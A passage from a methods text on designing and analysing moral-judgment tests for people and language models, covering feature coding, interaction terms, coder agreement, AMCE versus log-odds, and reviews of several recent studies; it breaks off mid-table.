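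Carelessness should also have its own column. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent work arguing that earlier researchers overlooked negligence. A severe outcome affects judgments partly because observers infer that the person must have been careless, and partly directly, especially when they decide on punishment. If a story doesn't say how carefully the cyclist was riding, a fractured skull may make the cyclist seem more reckless than a scraped knee does, and the estimated weight of severity will then include some of the effect of inferred carelessness.

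### Means, omissions and personal force

Other features concern how the harm comes about. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compares 18 pairs of dilemmas, with the two dilemmas in each pair differing in a single respect. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The man's body stops the boxcar, which saves five people. In three other dilemmas, Jeff fails to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, Frank pushes the man by hand, and Dennis diverts the boxcar away from the five, with the man falling in front of it as a side effect. Comparing Evan's case with Jeff's, Frank's and Dennis's isolates omission, physical contact, and harm used as a means, respectively.

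The 332 participants judged acts worse than omissions, means worse than side effects, and contact worse than no contact, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs of stories. On a seven-point scale, the gap between acting and omitting ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 points, and the gap between means and side effect from 0.24 to 1.12. A single pair therefore gives a poor estimate of a feature's weight, and the model should let the weight vary from story to story.

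Asking people which features influenced their judgments would have produced a different list. Participants adequately explained 81% of the act–omission differences they were asked about, but only 32% of the means–side-effect differences.

The contact feature turned out to be miscoded. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) distinguished contact from personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force but no contact. In a dilemma about lightening a speedboat to save five swimmers, the average permissibility rating was 2.28 for pushing a passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.30 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbles out. The earlier study had found an effect of contact because contact and personal force usually occur together.

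Greene and colleagues then recoded 19 of the 2006 dilemmas and found that personal force matters only in combination with intention. When the harm was a means, average permissibility was 3.58 without personal force and 2.92 with it. When the harm was a side effect, the averages were 4.25 and 4.53. An additive model can't represent this pattern, so a table that includes force also needs the product of force and means.

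In a 2006 study, many participants who could name physical contact as the reason for their judgment were reluctant to endorse it as morally valid. A tester can still include force as a moral feature, since it may affect the verdict, and report its weight separately for readers who think it should be zero.

Some features can account for the same variation in judgments. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgment mainly by changing how far people see the agent as the cause, while the difference between means and side effects works through perceived intention. If an analyst includes both omission and a rating of how far the agent caused the harm, the rating will account for much of omission's effect, and omission will appear to matter little.

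### Kinds of norm

Psychologists disagree about how to classify moral norms. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others, divides morality into partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, added later, liberty. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject separate foundations and propose that people condemn an act in proportion to the norm violation, the negative feeling it arouses and the harm they perceive. In their account, perceived harm involves an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim.

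The two theories lead to different tables for the same stories. The four stories below come from a set of vignettes that Kirgis (2025) gave to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. The ratings, from 0 to 4, are invented.

| Story | Foundation | Norm violation | Negative feeling | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway | Care | 3 | 3 | 3 |
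| An employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year | Loyalty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it for dinner | Sanctity | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Someone keeps an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one | None (social norm) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under moral foundations theory, the analyst turns the second column into yes-or-no features, one per foundation, with the merely unconventional acts as the baseline. Under dyadic morality, the analyst uses the three ratings. Putting both sets into one model tests the theories against each other. The foundations should have almost no weight once the ratings are included if Schein and Gray are right, but should keep some if they are separate concerns.

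The ratings are the weak point of this test. On the dyadic view, as The Psychologist describes it, people detect harm in many kinds of wrongdoing and fill it in where it seems absent, so the analyst can't simply declare the frozen chicken harmless. But if the same respondents rate harm and wrongness, their condemnation may inflate their harm ratings, which would favour the dyadic theory. Separate raters avoid this problem but hide the differences in perception that, on the dyadic theory, explain disagreement. A better approach is to vary the victim within the story. A paper by Womick, Kubin and Gray, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), reports that experimentally changing people's assumptions about who is vulnerable changes their moral evaluations.

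In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), proponents of dyadic morality suggest that they have disconfirmed moral foundations theory "on its own terms". SPSP also published a critique questioning whether such claims are too good to be true. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) summarize the human evidence as graded, with studies often recovering several dimensions that correlate with one another. A tester who records both the foundation and the ratings doesn't have to take a side in advance.

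Either way, the table should include products of intention and norm type, so that the analyst can test whether intention matters more for some norms than for others. Young and Saxe (2011) found that different moral domains have distinct cognitive signatures, and Kupfer and colleagues list moral content among the conditions that change how much people care about an agent's state of mind.

### Crossing norms with consequences

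The closest precedent in research on people is the CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017. In most classic dilemmas, a norm forbids an action that would save more lives than it takes. A person who rejects the action may respect the norm, care little about how many lives are saved, or prefer to do nothing. Gawronski's team wrote four versions of each of six scenarios, varying whether a norm forbids or requires the action and whether the benefits are larger or smaller than the harms.

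The model describes each answer as a path through a tree. With probability C, consequences determine the answer, and the person acts if the benefits are larger than the harms. Otherwise, the norm determines the answer with probability N. If neither does, the person follows a general preference, choosing inaction with probability I and action the rest of the time. If C, N and I are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, a person reaches the end of the tree and acts with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. The other paths that lead to action depend on the version of the dilemma.

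| Version | Paths to action | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, larger benefits | 0.30 + 0.14 | 44% |
| Norm forbids, smaller benefits | 0.14 | 14% |
| Norm requires, larger benefits | 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 | 79% |
| Norm requires, smaller benefits | 0.35 + 0.14 | 49% |

The original model gives reliable values for groups, but 24 answers are too few to estimate it for one person. Chen, Lugu and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test*, solved this by placing a Rasch equation at each branch. Every person then receives three trait scores, for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction. (Their printed Rasch formula has its sign reversed, so that a higher trait lowers the probability.)

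They fitted the tree to existing answers from 161 people. About 53% of the time, data simulated from the fitted model deviated from its predictions more than the real data did, which indicates a good fit. A tree that started with the norm branch failed the same check, at 0.03%. The new scores for consequences and norms correlated 0.85 and 0.83 with the original ones, but the score for inaction correlated only 0.50, perhaps because people reach the last branch only when the first two haven't determined their answer. People with higher psychopathy had lower scores on all three, most clearly on norms (−0.56).

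The E in Chen and colleagues' EIRTree-CNI model stands for "extended", because several paths can lead to the same answer. The model is not explanatory in the sense used here, because its coded features determine which answer each branch leads to but don't predict any thresholds. Each of the 24 items has three thresholds of its own, or 72 in all. These differ widely even between items with the same codes. Among the six items in which a norm forbids a beneficial action, the threshold at the first branch ranges from 0.37 to 5.68. An explanatory version would model these differences using further features, such as the number of lives at stake.

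With language models, a habit of answering "no" would also pass for a preference for inaction, because refusing to act always means answering "no".

### Controlled stories and natural cases

A tester can write stories to fit the feature table or collect existing cases and code them afterwards. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and had two experts code five factors: means or side effect, personal force, whether the harm was avoidable, who benefits, and whether the agent intervenes on the victim or on the instrument of harm. They concede that stories from online communities such as Reddit have greater external validity, but those stories lack experimental control. In real life, people who cause grave harm on purpose also tend to have bad motives and bad reputations, and coding collected cases cannot supply combinations of features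 that never occur in them.

Controlled stories are slow to write by hand. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to fill in a causal template instead. This produced 50 scenarios with eight versions each, varying whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from an action or an omission. GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers generated the two structures separately and checked them before adding the other features. Because severe harm can overshadow the rest of a scenario, they also had people rate the harms and benefits, and used only mild ones in the main experiment.

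Human participants in that experiment showed no clear preference for omissions over acts, contrary to the earlier findings. The template may partly explain this. In one scenario, an architect, Noor, renovates a park, which temporarily deprives the residents of it. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't intervene. That edit changes who renovates the park as well as whether Noor acts, so a second person now shares the responsibility. Even with a controlled story, researchers need to check that only the intended feature has changed.

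Controlled and natural stories work well together. Yu and colleagues used short vignettes to locate the moral foundations inside language models, then tested the result on human-labelled Reddit posts. An analyst could likewise estimate the weights from controlled stories and test how well they predict verdicts on natural ones.

### A feature table for the cyclist

So far, the cyclist has hit the pedestrian either by accident or on purpose. Cushman's results and the work on negligence suggest dividing that contrast into three steps.

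| Version | Careless | Expected to hit someone | Wanted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail a day after a service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cyclist is looking at a phone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cyclist forces a way through a crowd to catch a train | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The cyclist steers at the pedestrian out of spite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each version appears once with a scraped knee and once with a fractured skull, making eight stories. Each weight now measures the difference between one row and the next. The earlier intention weight of 1.2 might split into 0.5 for carelessness, 0.4 for expecting the collision and 0.3 for wanting it, or it might split quite differently and have another moral meaning. The table leaves out one of Cushman's combinations, in which a person wants a harm but doesn't expect to cause it, so we can't estimate the weight of wanting alone.

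Each column needs a written rule that decides borderline cases, such as a cyclist who knew that the brakes were old. Two coders should then apply the rules independently, without seeing any verdicts. Percentage agreement is a poor measure of their success, because two coders who almost always write 0 will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

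In Cushman, Young and Hauser's study, two coders agreed 89% of the time both on whether a participant's justification was adequate and on whether it failed to fit the participant's own verdicts. Kappa was 0.77 for the first code and 0.32 for the second. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 52% for the first code and 84% for the second, which was rarely assigned. By the standard the paper cites, the first kappa is excellent (above 0.75) and the second is less than fair (below 0.60).

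A language model can be one of the coders, as in the battery of propensity tests described earlier, but it shouldn't also be a respondent. If it misreads a story, the error will affect both the feature's code and the verdict, making the two seem related. Two language models may also share a misreading, so the tester should compare at least a sample of the models' codes with codes from people. GPT-4's trouble with means and side effects shows that the features hardest to code may also matter most.

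Even perfect agreement between coders establishes only what the text says, and respondents may not believe it. Greene and colleagues asked their participants how likely the footbridge plan was to work in reality, and those who expected a worse result than the story described found the action less acceptable. A tester can ask language models similar questions after they give a verdict, although whether a respondent uses the coded features is a separate question.

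### Features that move together

Suppose a tester wants to know whether respondents react to the seriousness of a harm or to the norm against killing, but every serious harm in the test is a killing. The last three columns of the table below give the predicted chance of condemnation under three pairs of weights, with an intercept of −1.

| Story | Grave | Killing | Grave 2, killing 0 | Grave 0, killing 2 | Grave 1, killing 1 |
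|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist scrapes a pedestrian's knee | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| A guest steals an umbrella | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| A cyclist kills a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A guest poisons the host | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| *Added:* a cyclist paralyses a pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The first four stories can't distinguish the three explanations, however many respondents answer them, because the two feature columns are identical and the data determine only the sum of their weights. The fifth story separates the two features, but it doesn't allow the tester to estimate an interaction, which would require a killing that does no grave harm.

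Exact overlap like this is easy to detect. lme4 drops one of the columns and prints a message, but a Bayesian program may give no warning and split the total between the two weights according to the priors.

Partial overlap is more common. If a set has ten stories about minor harms and ten about grave ones, and nine of the grave harms are killings, then severity and killing correlate at 0.90. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two features (with more features, r² comes from regressing one on all the others). Here it is 5.5, so the standard errors of both weights are roughly 2.3 times as large as they would be without the overlap. Only one story, the grave harm that isn't a killing, separates the two features, so anything odd about that story will affect the weights. Before collecting any answers, the tester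 should count the stories in each combination of features and write more for the combinations that have few.

If the overlap can't be removed, the analyst can still include both features as controls. Greene and colleagues did this with their three measures of how realistic people found the plan. They point out that they could correct for the measures' combined effect but couldn't tell which measure was responsible.

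### Do ready-made stories do the respondent's work?

A feature table requires stories that state their features clearly, and some critics regard that as a flaw. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that moral sensitivity, the ability to notice what matters in a messy situation, is a large part of moral competence. A story that mentions only the cyclist's motive and the pedestrian's injury doesn't test whether a model can pick out those details for itself.

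Their evidence comes from two experiments, each with nearly 600 judges who compared pairs of written answers, some by language models and some by ordinary people. With twelve published vignettes, the judges rated four of the six language models better than people at identifying the morally relevant features. With twelve new stories that hid those features among irrelevant details, they rated three of the six worse than people and none better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning against a human answer fell from about 53% with the vignettes to about 41% with the new stories.

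The reversal is suggestive, but the burying was not the only difference between the experiments. The second used different stories, judges and human answers, and the language models could have seen the published vignettes in training. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each language model's first answer. All six language models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones.

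The objection does limit what a feature weight means. A weight of 1.2 for intention describes how a respondent treats an intention that the story points out, but it doesn't show that the respondent would notice the same intention in a long email thread. A tester can measure the effect of presentation by crossing the moral features with a form feature. Half of the cyclist stories would state the motive in a plain sentence, and half would leave the respondent to infer it from a page about the weather, the traffic and an old quarrel. If the weight of intention were 1.2 when the motive is stated and 0.5 in the versions that leave it implicit, the difference of 0.7 would measure the loss of sensitivity on the same scale as the other feature weights.

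The irrelevant details can have columns too, with expected weights of zero. If a respondent condemned the cyclist more often in the rain, its weight for rain would differ from zero. But the tester still decides which details count as relevant. If respondents react to a detail that nobody coded, its effect will appear only as unexplained variation between stories.

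## What controlled changes to a scenario have shown

Since 2023, several research teams have varied the moral features of a scenario and recorded how language models' verdicts change. The effects they estimate would be terms in an explanatory model, but most teams report them as differences in percentages. The choice between percentages and log-odds can change which respondent looks more sensitive.

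### The average marginal component effect

Many of these experiments borrow a measure from political science called the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Jens Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. It is used in conjoint experiments, where people choose between options, such as two election candidates, whose attributes vary at random. The AMCE is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this average as taken over all the combinations in which the other attributes occur.

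The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, applied this method to 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people. An AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young means people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger person than the older one (*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, 2026).

For the cyclist, intention raised the chance of condemnation by about 24 percentage points when the injury was minor and by 29 when it was grave. The AMCE of intention is 27 points in a test with equal numbers of minor and grave injuries but 24 in a test with only minor injuries, although the weight in log-odds is 1.2 in both. An AMCE therefore depends on the mix of stories as well as on the respondent.

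The 24 and the 29 are conditional AMCEs, which are estimated with some of the other attributes held at chosen values. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes using them to test for interactions. The result of such a test can depend on the scale, as it did for the cyclist's two figures earlier.

### The first experiments

Nie and colleagues built MoCa from stories in 24 cognitive science papers. Twenty of the papers supplied 144 stories about causation, and the other four supplied the 62 moral stories. Twenty-five people answered a yes-or-no question about each story, which for the moral stories was whether the action was permissible. For each of the five moral factors, the researchers averaged the "yes" answers over all stories with one attribute and subtracted the average over all stories with the other. For language models, they used the probability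 of "yes" where they could obtain it.

People found an action more permissible when the agent's own life was also at stake, whereas GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003 tended to find it less permissible. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude were much more lenient than the other models towards harm that would have happened anyway. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4, like people, found harm less permissible when it involved personal force, and no model clearly found harm as a side effect more permissible than harm as a means.

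Each of these figures is an average weight for one respondent, in percentage points, and the differences between language models correspond to random slopes. But subtracting one average from another isolates a factor only if the other factors are balanced across the two sets of stories. If the stories with personal force also use harm as a means more often, the result for force includes some of the effect of means. A regression on all five factors would separate them as far as is possible with 62 stories. Given Greene and colleagues' results, it would also need a term for the product of force and means.

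A weight near zero can also come from poor reading, because a model that can't tell a means from a side effect can't give the difference any weight. Nie and colleagues gave language models a few worked examples and asked them to name the attributes in each story. Text-davinci-002, one of the better models at the time, identified the moral factors correctly 70.9% of the time.

Fränken and colleagues avoided the balance problem by crossing their three features in every generated scenario. They tested ten of the fifty scenarios on 100 people, each of whom rated sixteen stories. Their regression included random effects for participants and items, so it is close to a linear logistic test model with item error, but it predicts ratings on a linear scale. Making the harm a means rather than a side effect lowered permissibility ratings by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16), and making it avoidable rather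 than inevitable lowered them by 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31).

The paper reports no clear effect of acting rather than omitting, but it estimates that people rated acts 0.08 more permissible than omissions (0.02 to 0.15), the opposite of what the researchers predicted. The second agent in the omission versions may again explain this.

Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end or could have been avoided. Neither model clearly distinguished acts from omissions. The paper reports averages for each condition for these two models rather than fitted weights. Its regression for people included no interaction terms, although a fully crossed design would have allowed them.

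The size of such effects is harder to compare between people and language models than their direction. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models often showed larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less. Psychologists usually divide an effect by the spread of the answers, so a respondent that gives nearly the same answer every time can show a very large effect even when its average answer changes only slightly.

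### Adding context to a dilemma

The largest recent experiment of this kind is by Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started from dilemmas in an existing benchmark, MoralChoice, where one of two actions breaks a rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". In one of them, a gang holds a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o drafted up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them:

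- The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family".

The final set has 302 base dilemmas, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. All three types of variation exist for 108 dilemmas. The respondent chooses what to do instead of judging someone else, so the trait behind the answers is a readiness to break rules rather than to condemn others.

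Sauter and Schirmer asked every question in three forms, with the two actions in both orders and ten repetitions, which makes 60 answers per dilemma. The marginal action likelihood (MAL) is the probability of the rule-breaking action averaged over the forms:

MAL(x) = ⅓ [P(break rule | x, form 1) + P(break rule | x, form 2) + P(break rule | x, form 3)]

Each probability is the share of rule-breaking answers across both orders. The contextual preference shift (CPS) is the change in this average when the context is added:

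CPS(x) = MAL(x with context) − MAL(x)

The paper equates the average CPS with an average marginal component effect (AMCE). More exactly, the average CPS is a conditional AMCE, because each variation appears only when the other two are absent.

The median probability of breaking the rule in the base dilemmas was below 50% for 19 of the 22 language models. All three kinds of context made rule-breaking more likely for nearly every model, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points, based on the 108 dilemmas with all three variations for language models and on a survey on 20 dilemmas for people.

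| Respondents | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4 models) | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic (3) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Meta (4) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba's Qwen (4) | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral and derivatives (4) | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| People (132) | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

In explanatory-model terms, each column contains average weights on the percentage scale, and the spread within a column reflects random slopes. Averaging by developer hides some of that spread. Over the whole set, stated benefits shifted Qwen3-8B by 17.5 points and GPT-5.1 by 5.3. The weights also vary with the rule. Averaged over models, the relational shift was 15.7 points for "Do not deprive of pleasure", while the consequentialist shift for "Do not cheat" was 0.4. A fitted model would therefore need context weights that vary by both dilemma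 and respondent.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the design can't estimate interactions between contexts. If hostages are both screaming and family, the separate effects of 8 and 7 points might add together, or the second context might add almost nothing to the first.

They also acknowledge that they did not include a morally irrelevant change as a control. This gap is more serious because the base dilemmas averaged 36 words, while the consequentialist and emotional versions averaged 46 and 49. The additions all concern what breaking the rule would achieve, so they may work partly by drawing attention to that option. Adding ten words about the gang's hideout instead would have provided a comparison. The relational versions are only one or two words longer than the base, so length is a less plausible explanation for their effect.

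A smaller problem is that the researchers entered 50% for any form of a question to which a model gave no valid answer. A model that refused one form of the base dilemma but kept the rule every time in the varied version would seem to have moved by 17 points without changing any verdict. For most models, fewer than 5% of answers were invalid or refusals, so this probably matters only for Llama 2, which had many more.

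### Percentage points against log-odds

Suppose respondent E breaks the rule 50% of the time in a base dilemma and 62% of the time when the hostages are family, while respondent F goes from 5% to 12%.

| Respondent | Base | With context | Shift in points | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.49 |
| F | 5% | 12% | 7 | 0.95 |

E is more sensitive when measured by the change in probability, and F is more sensitive when measured by the change in odds. The context multiplies E's odds by 1.6 and F's by 2.6. For a small weight w, the shift in probability is roughly w × p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 5%, the same weight shifts the probability about five times as far for a respondent who starts at 50% as for one who starts at 5%.

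The two measures can give different results even for respondents with the same average starting rate. Suppose G breaks the rule 50% of the time in each of two dilemmas, while H breaks it 5% of the time in one and 95% in the other. If context has a weight of 1 for both respondents, G's rate rises to 73% in both dilemmas, a shift of 23 points. H's rates rise to 12.5% and 98.1%, an average shift of 5 points.

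Sauter and Schirmer report that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are less sensitive to context than older ones, but this decline may be partly a product of the probability scale. They also find that these developers' models are the most decisive, with most of their probabilities near 0 or 100%. Probabilities that close to the limits would shift little even if a model gave context the same weight as before. Their data are public, and fitting a log-odds model to the answers for each dilemma would show how much of the decline remains.

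The paper provides a partial check. A model's flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which context reverses its preferred action, and its boundary mass is the share in which its base probability lies within 10 percentage points of 50%. Models with a higher boundary mass tend to flip more often, as expected of respondents like G. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 have a low boundary mass but still flip often, so context must have a large effect on their log-odds.

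Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether a model's usual readiness to break rules predicts its shift, by regressing the 22 models' average probabilities with context on their base averages. A slope of 1 would mean that all models shift by the same number of points, wherever they start. The slopes were 1.07 for consequentialist context, 0.87 for emotional and 0.89 for relational, and every 95% interval included 1. They conclude that sensitivity is independent of the starting point, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. The emotional interval runs from 0.72 to 1.02. With a slope of 0.8, which is within that range, a model that starts at 25% would shift by 5 points more than one that starts at 50%.

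Log-odds are unstable near the ends of the scale. With 60 answers, the difference between one rule-breaking answer and three is 1.1 in log-odds, and if no answer breaks the rule, the log-odds are minus infinity. Separate log-odds for each pair of cells would be mostly noise, so the analyst needs a fitted model that pools information across dilemmas. Percentage points remain the better measure of how many decisions a change of context will alter, while log-odds are better for comparing how heavily two respondents weigh a feature.

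### The survey of people

The survey is the one place where Sauter and Schirmer fitted something close to an explanatory item response model. Each of the 132 participants saw one version of each dilemma. The model for their answers was a logistic regression with a random intercept for each participant and each dilemma:

logit P(person j breaks the rule in dilemma i) = 0.44 + context weight + uⱼ + qᵢ

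The context weight is 0 for the base version, and 0.44, 0.55 and 0.68 for the consequentialist, emotional and relational versions. In the notation used earlier, u is the person's θ and q is the item error. Dilemmas differed much more (standard deviation 1.25) than people did (0.55).

Given these numbers, the consequentialist context would raise rule-breaking from 61% to 71% for a typical person and dilemma. The average observed shift was smaller, at 8 points, because some dilemmas already drew nearly unanimous answers, which could shift less. The gap between E and F has the same cause.

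The three weights for human participants are in the opposite order from those of most language models, and the paper presents this as a difference in what influences the two groups' judgments. The evidence for the human order is thin. The largest difference between two weights is 0.24, less than twice the standard error of either (0.13). The statistical model also lacks random slopes for dilemmas, so it overstates how much information the twenty dilemmas provide about context. The participants were mostly young Europeans, and the instructions told them to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotional and family considerations over stated benefits.

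Sauter and Schirmer also compared people and language models dilemma by dilemma. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority most often in the base dilemmas (65%, counting "ambiguous" as a third possible answer). OpenHermes, a fine-tuned small Mistral model, agreed in only 35%, yet its emotional shifts correlated best with people's (rank correlation 0.61). With twenty dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and few of the 66 correlations do. The individual dilemmas are more informative than these correlations. When a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, context changed people's judgments a great deal and language models' judgments hardly at all. An explanatory model would represent this pattern as an interaction between context and the presence of an order, with a different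 size for each kind of respondent.

### Changing the weights from inside

In the paper's last experiment, Sauter and Schirmer tried to control Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity to context. They took the difference between the model's internal activations for the base and varied versions of the same dilemma. They averaged these differences into one direction per context and added multiples of that direction while the model processed 32 new dilemmas. Each added unit made rule-breaking more likely by 2.2 points in consequentialist versions, 2.6 in emotional versions and 1.7 in relational versions.

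They describe this as raising or lowering the model's sensitivity to context. But adding the same directions to the base versions made rule-breaking more likely by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit. If both versions were steered, the gap between them would barely change. In an explanatory model, the intervention looks like a change in θ, the general readiness to break rules, with almost no change in the weight of context. Fitting both terms to the steered answers would test this.

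### Responsibility and scarce treatment

A feature's weight can also depend on what the respondent has to decide. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, adapted vignettes from research on people. In these vignettes, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B drank, smoked, used drugs or ate badly, and Patient A has no such history. The researchers tested twelve language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gives 19 configurations. Each configuration went through every condition in ten sessions.

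The first experiment crossed the four kinds of behaviour with whether Patient B stopped after the diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour 4.42 on average, and the language models rated it 4.43. Stopping hardly changed this rating for either group, but it lowered ratings of responsibility for the disease and, most of all, for losing the transplant. This is an interaction between a moral feature and the question, like the one Cushman found for outcomes.

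The second experiment varied what Patient B could have known about the risks and asked who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest preferred to decide at random. Language models mostly preferred to decide at random. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and those without did so 24.7% of the time. The models also rated deciding by Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). They largely agreed with people about who was responsible but gave responsibility far less weight when allocating the kidney.

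Patient B's knowledge of the risks affected the language models' judgments much more than people's. When Patient B had no access to information about the risks, almost every configuration gave lower ratings of responsibility and fault, while people's ratings barely moved. Configurations without reasoning chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B knew the risks and 12.6% when Patient B had no access to the information, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A so rarely that their percentages had little room to fall. A small change in percentage points for them could therefore correspond to a similar difference in log-odds.

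The seven models that ran both with and without reasoning also provide a controlled test of its effect. Turning reasoning on raised responsibility ratings in five of them, by more than 0.7 points on average for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. It had little effect or slightly lowered ratings in Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite. An explanatory model would need a separate reasoning effect for each model, like the pair term in Bulut's analysis of coding agents. The gap between 9.4% and 24.7% is a poorer estimate of the effect of reasoning because the two groups contain different models. Llama-4-Scout, for instance, chose Patient A almost every time.

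Hosseini and colleagues compare averages and don't fit one model to all the answers. Such a model would have to treat the allocation as a choice among three options, with one set of weights for preferring Patient A to a random draw and another for preferring Patient B. It would also have to account for memory, because the language model could see the earlier questions and answers in each session. The researchers repeated the experiment with every question in isolation and got qualitatively the same results, so memory probably doesn't explain the main finding.

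### Intention and the way harm comes about

The kidney vignettes vary what a patient knew but not what anyone wanted, and the context experiment varies neither. Some evidence on intention comes from studying the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that this effect is stronger in fine-tuned language models than in the pretrained models they came from. The experiment measures how an outcome changes perceived intention, before any verdict is reached. The weight of severity can therefore include some of the effect of intention, as with the inferred carelessness that Kupfer and colleagues discuss.

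Two more stories about the cyclist would help to separate severity from intention. In one, the cyclist aims at the pedestrian and misses, and in the other, the cyclist causes serious harm purely by accident. If a respondent condemns the failed attempt more often than the accident, it gives intention more weight than severity, provided that each story describes the cyclist's state of mind explicitly.

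Current models' responses also depend on how the harm comes about. *CORDA* (2026) asked language models to follow a specified moral hierarchy in several dilemmas. They followed it more readily when the harm came from pulling a lever to divert a trolley than in a transplant case, where following it required more direct harm. *CORDA* suggests that safety training may have taught the models to avoid anything that resembles familiar kinds of harm. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a large weight for harm as a means. The trolley and transplant cases differ in causal role, directness and professional duty, so comparing them estimates the sum of several weights.

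When a scenario contrasts acts with omissions, a habit of answering "no" can be mistaken for a preference for inaction, as already noted for the CNI model. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that found both biases in language models. To investigate them further, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and recruited another 474 people.

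## Separating the verdict from the form of the question

The tendency to answer "no" is large enough to change what a tester concludes about a model. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, took everyday conflicts from Reddit and asked both whether the writer was wrong to do something and whether the writer would be wrong not to do it. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four language models. In moral dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no".

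A gap like this shows that something besides the case affected the answer, but not what. Suppose a tester asks four language models whether the cyclist who steered at the pedestrian did wrong, with "yes" printed before "no", and all four answer "yes". The first judges that the cyclist did wrong. The second favors the word "yes", the third favors whichever option comes first, and the fourth agrees with whatever the question proposes. The table shows their answers when the tester also asks whether the cyclist's conduct was acceptable and prints the options in both orders.

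| What drives the answer | Wrong? (yes, no) | Wrong? (no, yes) | Acceptable? (yes, no) | Acceptable? (no, yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | yes | yes | no | no |
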